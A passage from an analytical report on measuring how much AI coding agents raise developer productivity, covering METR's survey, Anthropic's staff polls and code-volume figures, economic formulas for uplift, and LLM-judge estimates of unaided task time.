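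For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. The median answers were an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027. People who used AI more, had used it longer or worked at startups reported larger gains. Everyone gave all three yearly figures in the same sitting, so the figures don't track change over time. A respondent who was sure that AI had improved a lot since 2025 could have lowered her 2025 figure to reflect that.

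### How consistent the answers were

METR could check people's answers to the three value questions against each other. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that, without AI, she would have produced about half as much value that month. METR expected these two answers to agree closely, but they differed meaningfully. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the other answers implied, because people sharing a job lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this. The answers were moderately correlated, and different people found different versions of the question easiest to answer.

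METR then gave each response points for signs of carelessness or contradiction. For example, a respondent got one point if her answers in months and in copies differed by a factor of three, and a second point if by a factor of ten. She got three points if her answers clearly conflicted on whether AI helped or hurt. METR removed the 10 of the original 359 people who had more than five points.

Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common fault was a breakdown of working time that added up to 150% or more. JetBrains also got shares that exceed 100%. The filter was lenient. A respondent could say that her work would have taken two months without AI, that she would have produced half the value, and that her team would need seven copies of her. Those answers imply uplifts of 2x, 2x and 7x, but they earn only two points. Most of METR's results hardly changed when it made the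 filter stricter or looser. The median for speed was less stable, so the 3x is less reliable than the figures for value.

Even perfectly consistent answers would show only that people have a settled opinion. Suppose a developer believes that AI doubles the value of her work. She will answer two months, two copies and one half, and pass every check. If the true uplift is 1.2x, all three answers are wrong by the same factor, because they all come from the same mistaken belief. Respondents who guess that METR will compare their answers could also adjust them to fit.

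Agreement between surveys has the same limitation. METR points out that the 1.3x for March 2025 is consistent with its first experiment, which took place around that time and in which developers perceived a gain of about 32%. But METR could check only the experiment's 16 open-source developers, and AI had actually slowed them down. The survey's respondents were different people doing a wider range of work, so AI may well have helped them, but the match between the two estimates is no reason to trust the 1.3x.

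### Who gave low answers, and who gave very high ones

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They know the earlier experiment well, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their estimates more accurate. But they may have over-corrected, or they may do different work from other respondents, with fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

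If METR's preferred explanation is right, the medians for everyone else are probably too high, since most people have not spent months thinking about how developers misjudge AI. If the staff over-corrected, we can infer little about other people's estimates from theirs. In both cases, people's estimates would depend partly on what they have read about productivity research, which is a weakness in a measure of productivity. If the staff instead gave different answers because their work differs, that would be no reason to doubt the overall medians.

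At the other extreme, seven people gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains, because it saw no such enormous increase in value. Two others described agents doing things that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

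Seven people out of 349 can't move the survey's median much, whatever they answer. They could affect the mean more. If all seven had answered 10x and the truth was 2x, correcting them would lower it by 0.16. The review is more useful because it is the only point at which METR compared answers with actual work. METR could properly check two cases, and both failed the check. But it chose the cases because they were extreme, so their failure rate can't be applied to people who answered 1.5x.

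### The 29% of salary

People who say that AI doubles the value of their work should be reluctant to lose their AI tools. METR therefore asked them what they would give up to keep the tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary.

That is roughly what we would expect from the lower estimates of value. At an uplift of 1.4x, a worker without AI produces 1/1.4, or 71%, of the value she produces with it, so she loses 29%. At 2x she would lose half. The match with 1.4x is probably a coincidence, though, because an employee who produces less for a month usually gets the same pay. Her employer bears most of the loss, so a worker who cared only about money might give up nothing. Others might pay to avoid a month of tedious typing, even if AI did not increase their output.

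METR considers the evidence weak. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate respondents' base pay from their employer and location instead of asking them what they earned. The answers varied enormously, and some people said they would give up more than their entire estimated pay. Nobody who answered had to give anything up, unlike the developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour.

### Anthropic's poll of its research staff

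The best-known estimate from inside an AI company is higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet released. The median respondent reported about four times as much output with the model as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work such as dashboards that nobody would otherwise have built.

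Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower" than respondents reported, but doesn't estimate by how much. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

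It is also unclear what a fourfold gain would mean for the company as a whole. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a literal reading, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and one where its technical staff had no AI but each did four hours of work for every hour they do now. A respondent who remembered that the last script she wrote with Claude took a quarter of the usual time was answering a much narrower question.

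Anthropic's own calculation shows a large gap between the uplift in output its staff report and the effect on research progress. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the report on testing that accompanies the model, Anthropic estimates that its overall research progress is less than twice what it would be without AI. Because research also needs computing power and extra work brings diminishing returns, doubling the pace by raising staff output would take an uplift of roughly 40x, about ten times what staff reported. If progress grows as a constant power of researchers' output, that implies an exponent of about 0.19 (log 2 / log 40), and a fourfold uplift would raise the pace by only about 30%. Anthropic has a reason to overstate the effect, since it sells the model, but also a reason to understate it, since its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace because of AI as crossing a threshold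 for dangerous capability.

According to the same system card, staff credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks of use. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that this exercise was one-sided, since it did not look for contributions that people had overlooked. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspects that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as the numbers for the previous model did.

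Comparisons between polls are no more reliable. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version cites an earlier poll about Claude Opus 4.6, in which 16 employees estimated gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. The commenter converts the mean to 2.52x and concludes that Mythos Preview is about 59% better for productivity. But this compares an arithmetic mean with a 4x figure that Anthropic describes as a median in one place and a geometric mean in another. Comparing the medians, 2x and 4x, gives an improvement of 100%. The first poll was so small that a few different respondents could change either result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, also saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in a small survey of a company's own employees.

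Two later system cards report no new poll figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, mentions internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on usage and output. By these measures, the pace of AI progress has increased but is well short of doubling, and the gain is mostly in engineering, with less in research judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, from September, includes an assessment by METR, which suspects that the original reports of 4x may have been too high. METR also expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had. Both judgments can be true, since people can overestimate a gain that is still growing.

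The 4x estimate from Anthropic's staff is hard to compare with METR's survey. It is higher than METR's median for speed and at least twice its medians for value, but Anthropic's staff were using a stronger model, which their employer had made, and answering a question about output. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, including ones they took up because AI made them quick. The wording about projects they would have worked on regardless should have limited this if people read it carefully.

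### What surveys can add

METR still recommends surveys, arguing that benchmarks, experiments and usage data also miss things. Experiments become more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay people for the extra hours they spend working without it. A survey is cheap, reaches many kinds of workers, and can run inside an AI company whose code and projects are secret. It can also collect information that logs don't contain, such as which of the agent's abilities impressed people most.

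METR mainly recommends that AI companies define the question more carefully and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much AI has increased the value of other people's work. Managers and researchers may be less attached to their own habits, and they see what a team delivers. But a manager who has never timed the work without AI is also guessing, possibly from what the team has told her, and she may be biased if she argued for the AI budget.

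METR would shorten its own survey, since many people complained of fatigue. It would also make the salary question more realistic by actually taking AI away from some people for a month, with a probability they know in advance, so that a careless answer could have consequences for them. Asking employers what they would pay to keep the tools would address the problem that workers don't bear the loss. METR would also ask about other tools for comparison, possibly the internet and calendars. If people said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep a calendar, the same answer about AI would be much weaker evidence of its value.

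Finally, METR wants to survey the same people again, and in March 2027 it could compare their forecast of 2.5x with what they then report. A large miss would show that people judge the growth of their own gains poorly, but a close match would be less informative, because the later figure would also be their own estimate and they may remember what they predicted.

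## When agents change which tasks get done

Suppose a developer keeps doing her usual ten four-hour tasks by hand and has an agent build thirty small extras, such as a chart of the team's open bugs and a script that tidies old files. Her delegation share by tasks is 75%, although she has delegated none of her original work.

Weighting each task by the hours it would take by hand doesn't fix this. If each extra would have taken her four hours, the agent did 120 of 160 hours' worth of work, which is again 75%. But she would never have spent 120 hours on charts and tidying scripts, and she has them because each now takes her only a few minutes.

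Anthropic's staff estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude, so the case exaggerates a common one. How much it distorts a delegation share depends on the value of the extra tasks, and METR has adapted some old ideas from economics to that question.

### Three measures of uplift

AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and people respond by changing what they do. METR therefore separates a developer's old tasks, which she would do on a typical day without AI, from her new tasks, which she does on a typical day when AI is available. There are then three kinds of uplift:

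- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work without it.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define them as follows, in slightly different notation:

uplift on old tasks = Σ tⱼxⱼ / Σ t′ⱼxⱼ

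uplift on new tasks = Σ tⱼx′ⱼ / Σ t′ⱼx′ⱼ

uplift in value = u(x′) / u(x)

Here tⱼ and t′ⱼ are the hours one task of type *j* takes without and with AI, xⱼ and x′ⱼ are how many such tasks she does in each case, and *u* is the value of the whole day's work.

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%.

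The uplift in value lies between these two. With AI, she could finish her old tasks in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, which would give her a third more of everything. She would choose a different mix only if she preferred it, so she gains at least 33%. Without AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new tasks in eight hours, but she chose four of each instead. The old day was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new one, so the new day is worth at most 50% more.

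The true figure depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an increase of 41%.

The limits are much further apart when AI has a larger effect on how long tasks take. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Under the same formula for value, the engineer again splits her day equally and goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to four.

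| | Pull request falls from 1 hour to ½ | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| New tasks | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, she could truthfully say that her day's work would have taken three days without AI, but she produces only about 2.2 times as much value as before.

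Economists have known this ordering since the 1920s from studying price indexes, where they ask how much people gain when some goods get cheaper and they buy more of them. The ordering assumes that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, which fails if the engineer's team needs four documents and has no use for a fifth. It also assumes that the engineer is free to choose her tasks, chooses the most valuable mix, and knows how much AI speeds up each kind of work.

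METR warns that the order can reverse if people misjudge AI or have other aims. Suppose AI actually slows pull requests from 60 minutes to 75, but the engineer in the first example believes it speeds them up, and moves to six hours of pull requests and two of documents. Her old tasks would take 9 hours instead of 8, which makes her 11% slower on them. On her new tasks she is 15% slower. The value of her day's work falls by about 23%, which is outside both limits, because she has moved time toward the work that AI made slower. Developers in METR's first experiment also believed AI sped them up when it slowed them down, so the limits are most reliable when someone has checked the speedups.

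Studies of AI and productivity measure different kinds of uplift, often without specifying which. Asking how long last month's work would have taken without AI measures uplift on new tasks, which may be one reason the median for speed in METR's survey was higher than the medians for value. Experiments can shift from one measure to the other. Cunningham (2026) points out in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that most participants in METR's first experiment had not been using AI much, so the tasks they submitted were close to old tasks. Developers who already rely on agents will submit more of the tasks that agents do well. A later experiment could therefore find a larger uplift even if AI had not improved at any particular task.

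### Tasks that become worth doing

Cunningham compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota without changing the price of other cars. METR has therefore started calling a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and if it adds much less value than one would expect from the time saved.

*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began using Claude Code to build personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Cursor and the earlier Opus 4 had not saved him enough effort to make building apps worthwhile. Each app now took minutes instead of the months it would have taken before, but Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be a mistake to infer that his productivity had massively increased. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him relative to the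 effort they required. When someone did none of a task before AI and does a lot of it now, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

The apps are better evidence about capability than about productivity. He presumably wanted apps only mildly, as before, and started making them when a new model could do the job. An observer who saw only that his delegation share had risen could rightly suspect that the agent had improved, but would be wrong to conclude that it had taken over his work.

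Cadillac tasks are worth doing when they are worth more than the time they take with an agent. Suppose a dashboard takes four hours to build by hand and ten minutes with an agent. If the developer never built it by hand, it was presumably worth less to her than four hours of her other work. If she builds it with an agent, she expects it to be worth more than ten minutes of that work. Its value could be anywhere in that 24-fold range, but a share measured in hours of work by hand always counts it as four hours.

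The upper end is sometimes realistic. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors in its programming interface a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, or roughly ten hours per fix. Anthropic hadn't assigned an engineer to spend four years on the job, so it apparently didn't think the fixes were worth that much. But customers notice when errors almost disappear, and the fixes were probably worth far more than the time spent supervising Claude. The company may also have undervalued the job because nobody realised it was possible. Anthropic says people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads.

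An extra is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than a task the agent has taken over. The break-even rule, *p* > *a*/*H*, assumes that the developer does the task by hand if the agent fails. With an extra, she goes without it, so trying is worthwhile if *pV* > *a*, where *V* is the result's value in hours of her time. If the dashboard is worth an hour and takes her ten minutes to request and look over, the break-even reliability is one in six. An agent that failed four times out of five would still be worth trying, and if she kept only the successes, her record of merged work would contain none of the failures.

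Agents also create new work for the people who use them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Employees responded with "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what their agents are doing. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

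Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees this as an example of a principle that safety researchers arrived at in the 1980s, when computers began to control dangerous machinery. The principle is that automation changes the work people do and creates some entirely new work, rather than simply reducing it. If Claude writes the code for a tool that monitors Claude, that code raises the agents' share of the code, even though the tool wouldn't be needed without agents.

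### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures for code per engineer illustrate why the value of the extra work matters. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but elsewhere in the same article it gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years hardly matters, but they rose during 2025. Including that year would raise the baseline and make an eightfold increase a stronger claim.

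Anthropic's amended filing for its share offering puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial news site. That would be more than five times the previous quarter's figure. It is hard to reconcile with the Korean summary of Anthropic's employment study, which says that commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer have risen 5.1-fold since December 2025. Code per engineer was then about 2.5 times the 2024 level, so if commits had stayed the same size, it would have reached only about 13 times that level. Either commits have become several times larger or the filing counts code differently.

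Few people, if any, think engineers have become eight times as productive, let alone 45 times. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would probably rise less than twofold, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that this would require the quality of committed code to have dropped a lot, even though good organizations hold developers responsible for what they submit. But code can be well written and still serve a feature that hardly anyone needs. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's engineers deleted and reverted agents' code no more often than people's. This is some reassurance about the code's quality, but it doesn't show that the code was useful, since well-written code for an unused dashboard can stay in a repository for years.

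### Kwa's estimate

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's output as a whole. The model combines the quantity of code, *c*, with the quantity of everything else a researcher produces, *o*, such as plans, experiments and written results:

Y = c^β · o^(1−β)

Here *Y* is total output and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If code increases by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, total output increases by a factor

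U = M^β

If researchers spent half their time coding, *U* is √8, or about 2.83. AI would then be as useful to them as working 2.83 times as fast at everything.

The one-half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and Kwa is quite unsure of it. *U* depends heavily on this figure. It would be 1.87 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.29 if it took 70%. At one-third, *U* is 2, so any share below that would bring Kwa's estimate below a doubling, even without any doubts about the code itself.

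The result is much less sensitive to how far coding can substitute for other work. Code and other work might be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, or like butter and margarine, where either will do. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is near zero for the shoes, very large for the spreads, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. In the general version of the model, with *g* as the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding,

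U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa holds *M* at 8 and β at one-half, then varies σ:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When other work is a bottleneck (σ = 0.5), researchers who can code faster move most of their time to that other work, so AI would have to make them about 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code. When code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 2), they spend more of their time coding, and a speedup of less than five times is enough. The overall productivity gain is nearly the same in both cases, because the speedup is much larger in the first but code is less useful there.

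They cancel this well only because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. For σ near 1, the effect of σ on *U* is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is e². If the reported 45 were correct, the same equations would give results from 3.7 at σ = 0.5 to 12.2 at σ = 2. So Kwa's method may have worked for one quarter at Anthropic and be of little use for the next.

All of this treats every line of code as equal. Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code. For instance, if researchers had divided their coding time evenly between the two, AI might make them 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66 over the range of divisions Kwa finds plausible.

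### How the uplift could be below two

If half of working time is spent on code, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2 when *M* is 4. So the estimate falls to 2 if half of the new code is padding, and falls further if more than half is.

Some of the extra code is probably wordier. In METR's first experiment, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa calculates that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by 1.83, a rough central value that Kwa calls "sketchy", reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4, and the version with high-stakes and low-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

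Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause. This is a fair point about the growth, but Kwa acknowledges that it has a gap, because nobody stops code from getting longer when people have too much of it to read.

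The other cause could be that some of the code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for the sake of one check. Such code can't be worthless if they choose their work sensibly. AI makes most of them less than 25 times as fast at it, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core coding, or they would have done better to write core code by hand. But that minimum is only 4%, so the code could still be worth very little. If output rises eightfold but half of it is worth a tenth as much as the rest, the effective increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.1, before any allowance for wordiness.

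The whole calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If they do, a large increase in code is a sign that code is valuable. Kwa considers the assumption somewhat dubious, because writing code with agents is fun. Someone who doubts that code is so valuable can instead take the same increase as a sign that people write too much of it. An AI company also has good commercial reasons to write code that does nothing for research, such as new features for its products.

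Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's experiments with developers, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to concluding so much from a single metric. In a comment that Kwa reproduces, Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. Under those assumptions, he says, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and "the argument falls apart". In Kwa's formula, 2.5 gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also thinks that who counts as a contributor matters more than Kwa allows.

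Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, partly because the model counts only AI's speedup of coding. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22. Anthropic could resolve some of this uncertainty from its records, for instance by removing unneeded lines from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left. Until it does, the model is useful mainly for showing that an eightfold increase in code is compatible with an uplift between 1.5 and 3, and less so for choosing a number in that range.

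A METR team later examined Anthropic's progress more directly, over 11 weeks between August and October 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher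 Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Kwa converts researcher uplift into a pace of progress using Greenblatt's rule that the pace grows as the uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic's spring calculation implies an exponent of about 0.19, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's result fits the exponent of 0.55 better, but it describes a later period with stronger models, so it doesn't confirm Kwa's figure for the spring.

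### Comparing shares over time

A delegation share based on whatever people are working on reflects both agents taking over old tasks and people adding new ones. In the example where a pull request goes from five hours to one, suppose that agents now write all the pull requests. If each task is measured by the hours it would take by hand, agents do 20 of the 24 hours of work in the new mix of tasks, or 83%. In the old mix, the same agents would do four of the eight hours, or 50%. The other 33 percentage points come from the engineer's decision to take on more pull requests.

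The simplest remedy is to fix a set of tasks and ask at each date how many of them people would delegate. For the developer with thirty extras, a list drawn up before she had an agent would give a share of zero. The tasks have to be specific, because the tasks people delegate within a broad category may differ from the ones they did before. METR raises this problem with a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They combined the time saved on requests to Claude, about 80%, with the share of work in the corresponding job categories, about 11%. But within each category, people may use Claude for the requests where it saves the most time, and may make many of those requests only because Claude is available. The category "fixing bugs" would have the same problem. A developer who still fixes ten serious bugs by hand, and now has an agent fix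 thirty trivial ones that she used to ignore, would count as delegating 75% of her bug-fixing, even though she still does all of her earlier bug-fixing herself.

A fixed list also goes out of date. Some tasks a developer did in 2024 no longer exist, and some she now considers essential began as extras. Statistical agencies have the same problem with consumer prices, so they regularly replace part of the basket of goods and link the old series to the new. A company could do this with a list of tasks, as long as it measured the share on both the old and new lists while they overlap.

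Another approach is to keep the current tasks but weight them by value. If the developer's ten original tasks are worth four hours each to her and the thirty extras are worth 15 minutes each, agents account for 7.5 hours out of 47.5, or 16%, instead of 75%. However, someone has to estimate these values, and people are no better able to do that than to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

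Companies already publish shares that differ by this much. According to Redwood Research, AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in the autumn of 2025, but perhaps closer to 90% counting scripts that people ran once and threw away. Claude's share of the codebase was more than 90% in September 2026, according to the filing that 金融界 describes. That same month, Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two figures don't conflict, because leading work is more demanding than writing the code for it, and much of research isn't code. The 26% is probably closer to a share by value, though that depends on what Anthropic means by "leads".

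Cunningham proposes ways to find out which tasks people would drop if AI were less convenient. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would choose with and without it, or add an artificial delay, such as a few minutes of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and see what people stop delegating. If each of the thirty extras takes the developer five minutes and is worth 15 minutes to her, a delay of more than ten minutes per task would make her give up all of them, and her share would fall from 75% to zero. A developer whose agent had taken over four-hour tasks would accept the same delay and keep delegating them.

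It also helps to know how people divided their time before they had agents. Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at work that takes up 10% of her time. If 10% was her share before AI, Cunningham's formulas give a gain in total output of 8.7% when the work can't substitute for anything else, and 40% when it substitutes fairly easily (σ = 2). If 10% is her current share, the gain is 40% when the work can't substitute and 8.7% when σ = 2. A survey or log that begins after people have adopted agents records only the current share. With both shares, one can estimate how readily she substitutes one kind of work for another, and so how much she has gained, provided that she divides her time sensibly.

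## Evidence from transcripts and code repositories

A developer who gives agents eight of her ten tasks has a delegation share of 80%, whether the tasks are spelling corrections or week-long projects and whether the agents finish them or fail. Much of this missing detail is in her transcripts and her project's history, which record what she asked for, what the agent did, how often she corrected it and which code she merged. Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't let theirs read users' messages, so most studies use LLM judges and depend on the accuracy of the judges' estimates.

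### How an LLM judge estimates unaided time

Amy Deng ran the METR pilot that found savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. She collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff had produced in January 2026, and calculated a factor for each person and day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

For the numerator, GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarizing the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would need to produce the successful part of the output. It was instructed to exclude work that the user had rejected or abandoned and work that existed only because of the agent, such as configuring it or fixing trivial bugs it had introduced. For the missing spreadsheet row, GPT-5 would count finding the loop, correcting it and writing the test, but not the agent's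 explanation of the change.

To measure the time a person spent working with AI, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running in it. This method misses time spent reading without typing. If a developer sends a request at 10:00, reads the result from 10:10 to 10:50 and then types her approval, it records 20 minutes, although she spent about 40. For a task that takes two hours by hand, the speedup factor would be 6 instead of 3. The method can also overstate the time, since a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

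Deng checked the judge against 34 estimates by METR staff, most of them about their own transcripts. On average, the judge came within a factor of two to three of the human figure. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one. The judge and the staff ranked the tasks similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, though the staff's figures were also guesses.

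Deng calls the result a soft upper bound on uplift because most of the known errors raise it. The judge usually gave longer times than the staff did. It tended to count a task as finished if the user quit without complaining, and because it saw one transcript at a time, it could count work that the next session undid. Its estimates also assumed a general software engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished it by hand faster than a generalist. Several of them estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their figures were lower than the judge's. Developers in METR's first experiment overestimated how much AI helped them, so estimates even higher than the staff's own are probably too high.

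The factor also covers only the hours people spent with Claude Code. In Deng's example, someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5. Some of the work was also optional, so the time saved overstates its value. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that work making up 47% of their estimated hours would not have happened without AI.

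The seven people worked at METR and used the same tool in the same month, yet their factors differed almost ninefold. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng can't say whether running more agents caused the larger savings, or whether the extra tasks were worth much. If running more agents did cause the larger savings, a company's average factor could rise several-fold because its staff adopted that person's habits.

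### Days of merged work in the Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to public data, using 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into its Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. For each one, it asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how long an experienced engineer would need to make the change without AI, and took the median. It then divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor committed parts of the change, and added up each contributor's hours per day. If the estimates are right, nobody could have done more than 24 hours of this work in one day unaided.

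The results for the 41 core contributors were as follows. The first and last quarters are incomplete.

| Quarter | Days worked, all contributors | Days with 12 hours or more | Days with 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch highlights a rise from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% represents only two days. The following quarter, with three days out of 422, is a better starting point. The largest proportional increase, from 1% to 5%, came between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. This increase fits Karpathy's account of the winter better than DX's small rise in merged AI code does. But the people who build Codex are not typical developers, and quarterly figures can't show whether anything changed in December.

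The three judges ranked the pull requests almost identically but disagreed about the hours. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle judge puts a day at 30 hours, another might put it at 20, which would remove it from the last column. Estimates that are consistently too high or too low would also change the size of the increase. If the middle estimates are half the true times, the days that exceeded 24 hours are those in the 12-hour column, and their share rose 3.5-fold from the third quarter of 2025 instead of almost twelvefold. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size. METR's 34 human estimates can't show whether the judges' estimates are too high or too low, because Epoch's judges saw code changes instead of transcripts.

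Commit dates are another source of error. If an engineer works on a change for three days and commits all of it on the third, Epoch's method will assign three days' work to that day. This may explain why the estimates for a few days exceeded 24 hours of work even in mid-2025, but it would explain the increase only if engineers had started to commit less often.

A merged pull request is better evidence of what agents can do than a request in a transcript, because it is finished work that someone accepted. But a contributor's daily total can be large even when no single task is. If three agents each complete a ten-hour change in a day, the contributor's total is 30 hours. Totals like that could become more common because people learn to run agents in parallel.

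### Requests for a day's work

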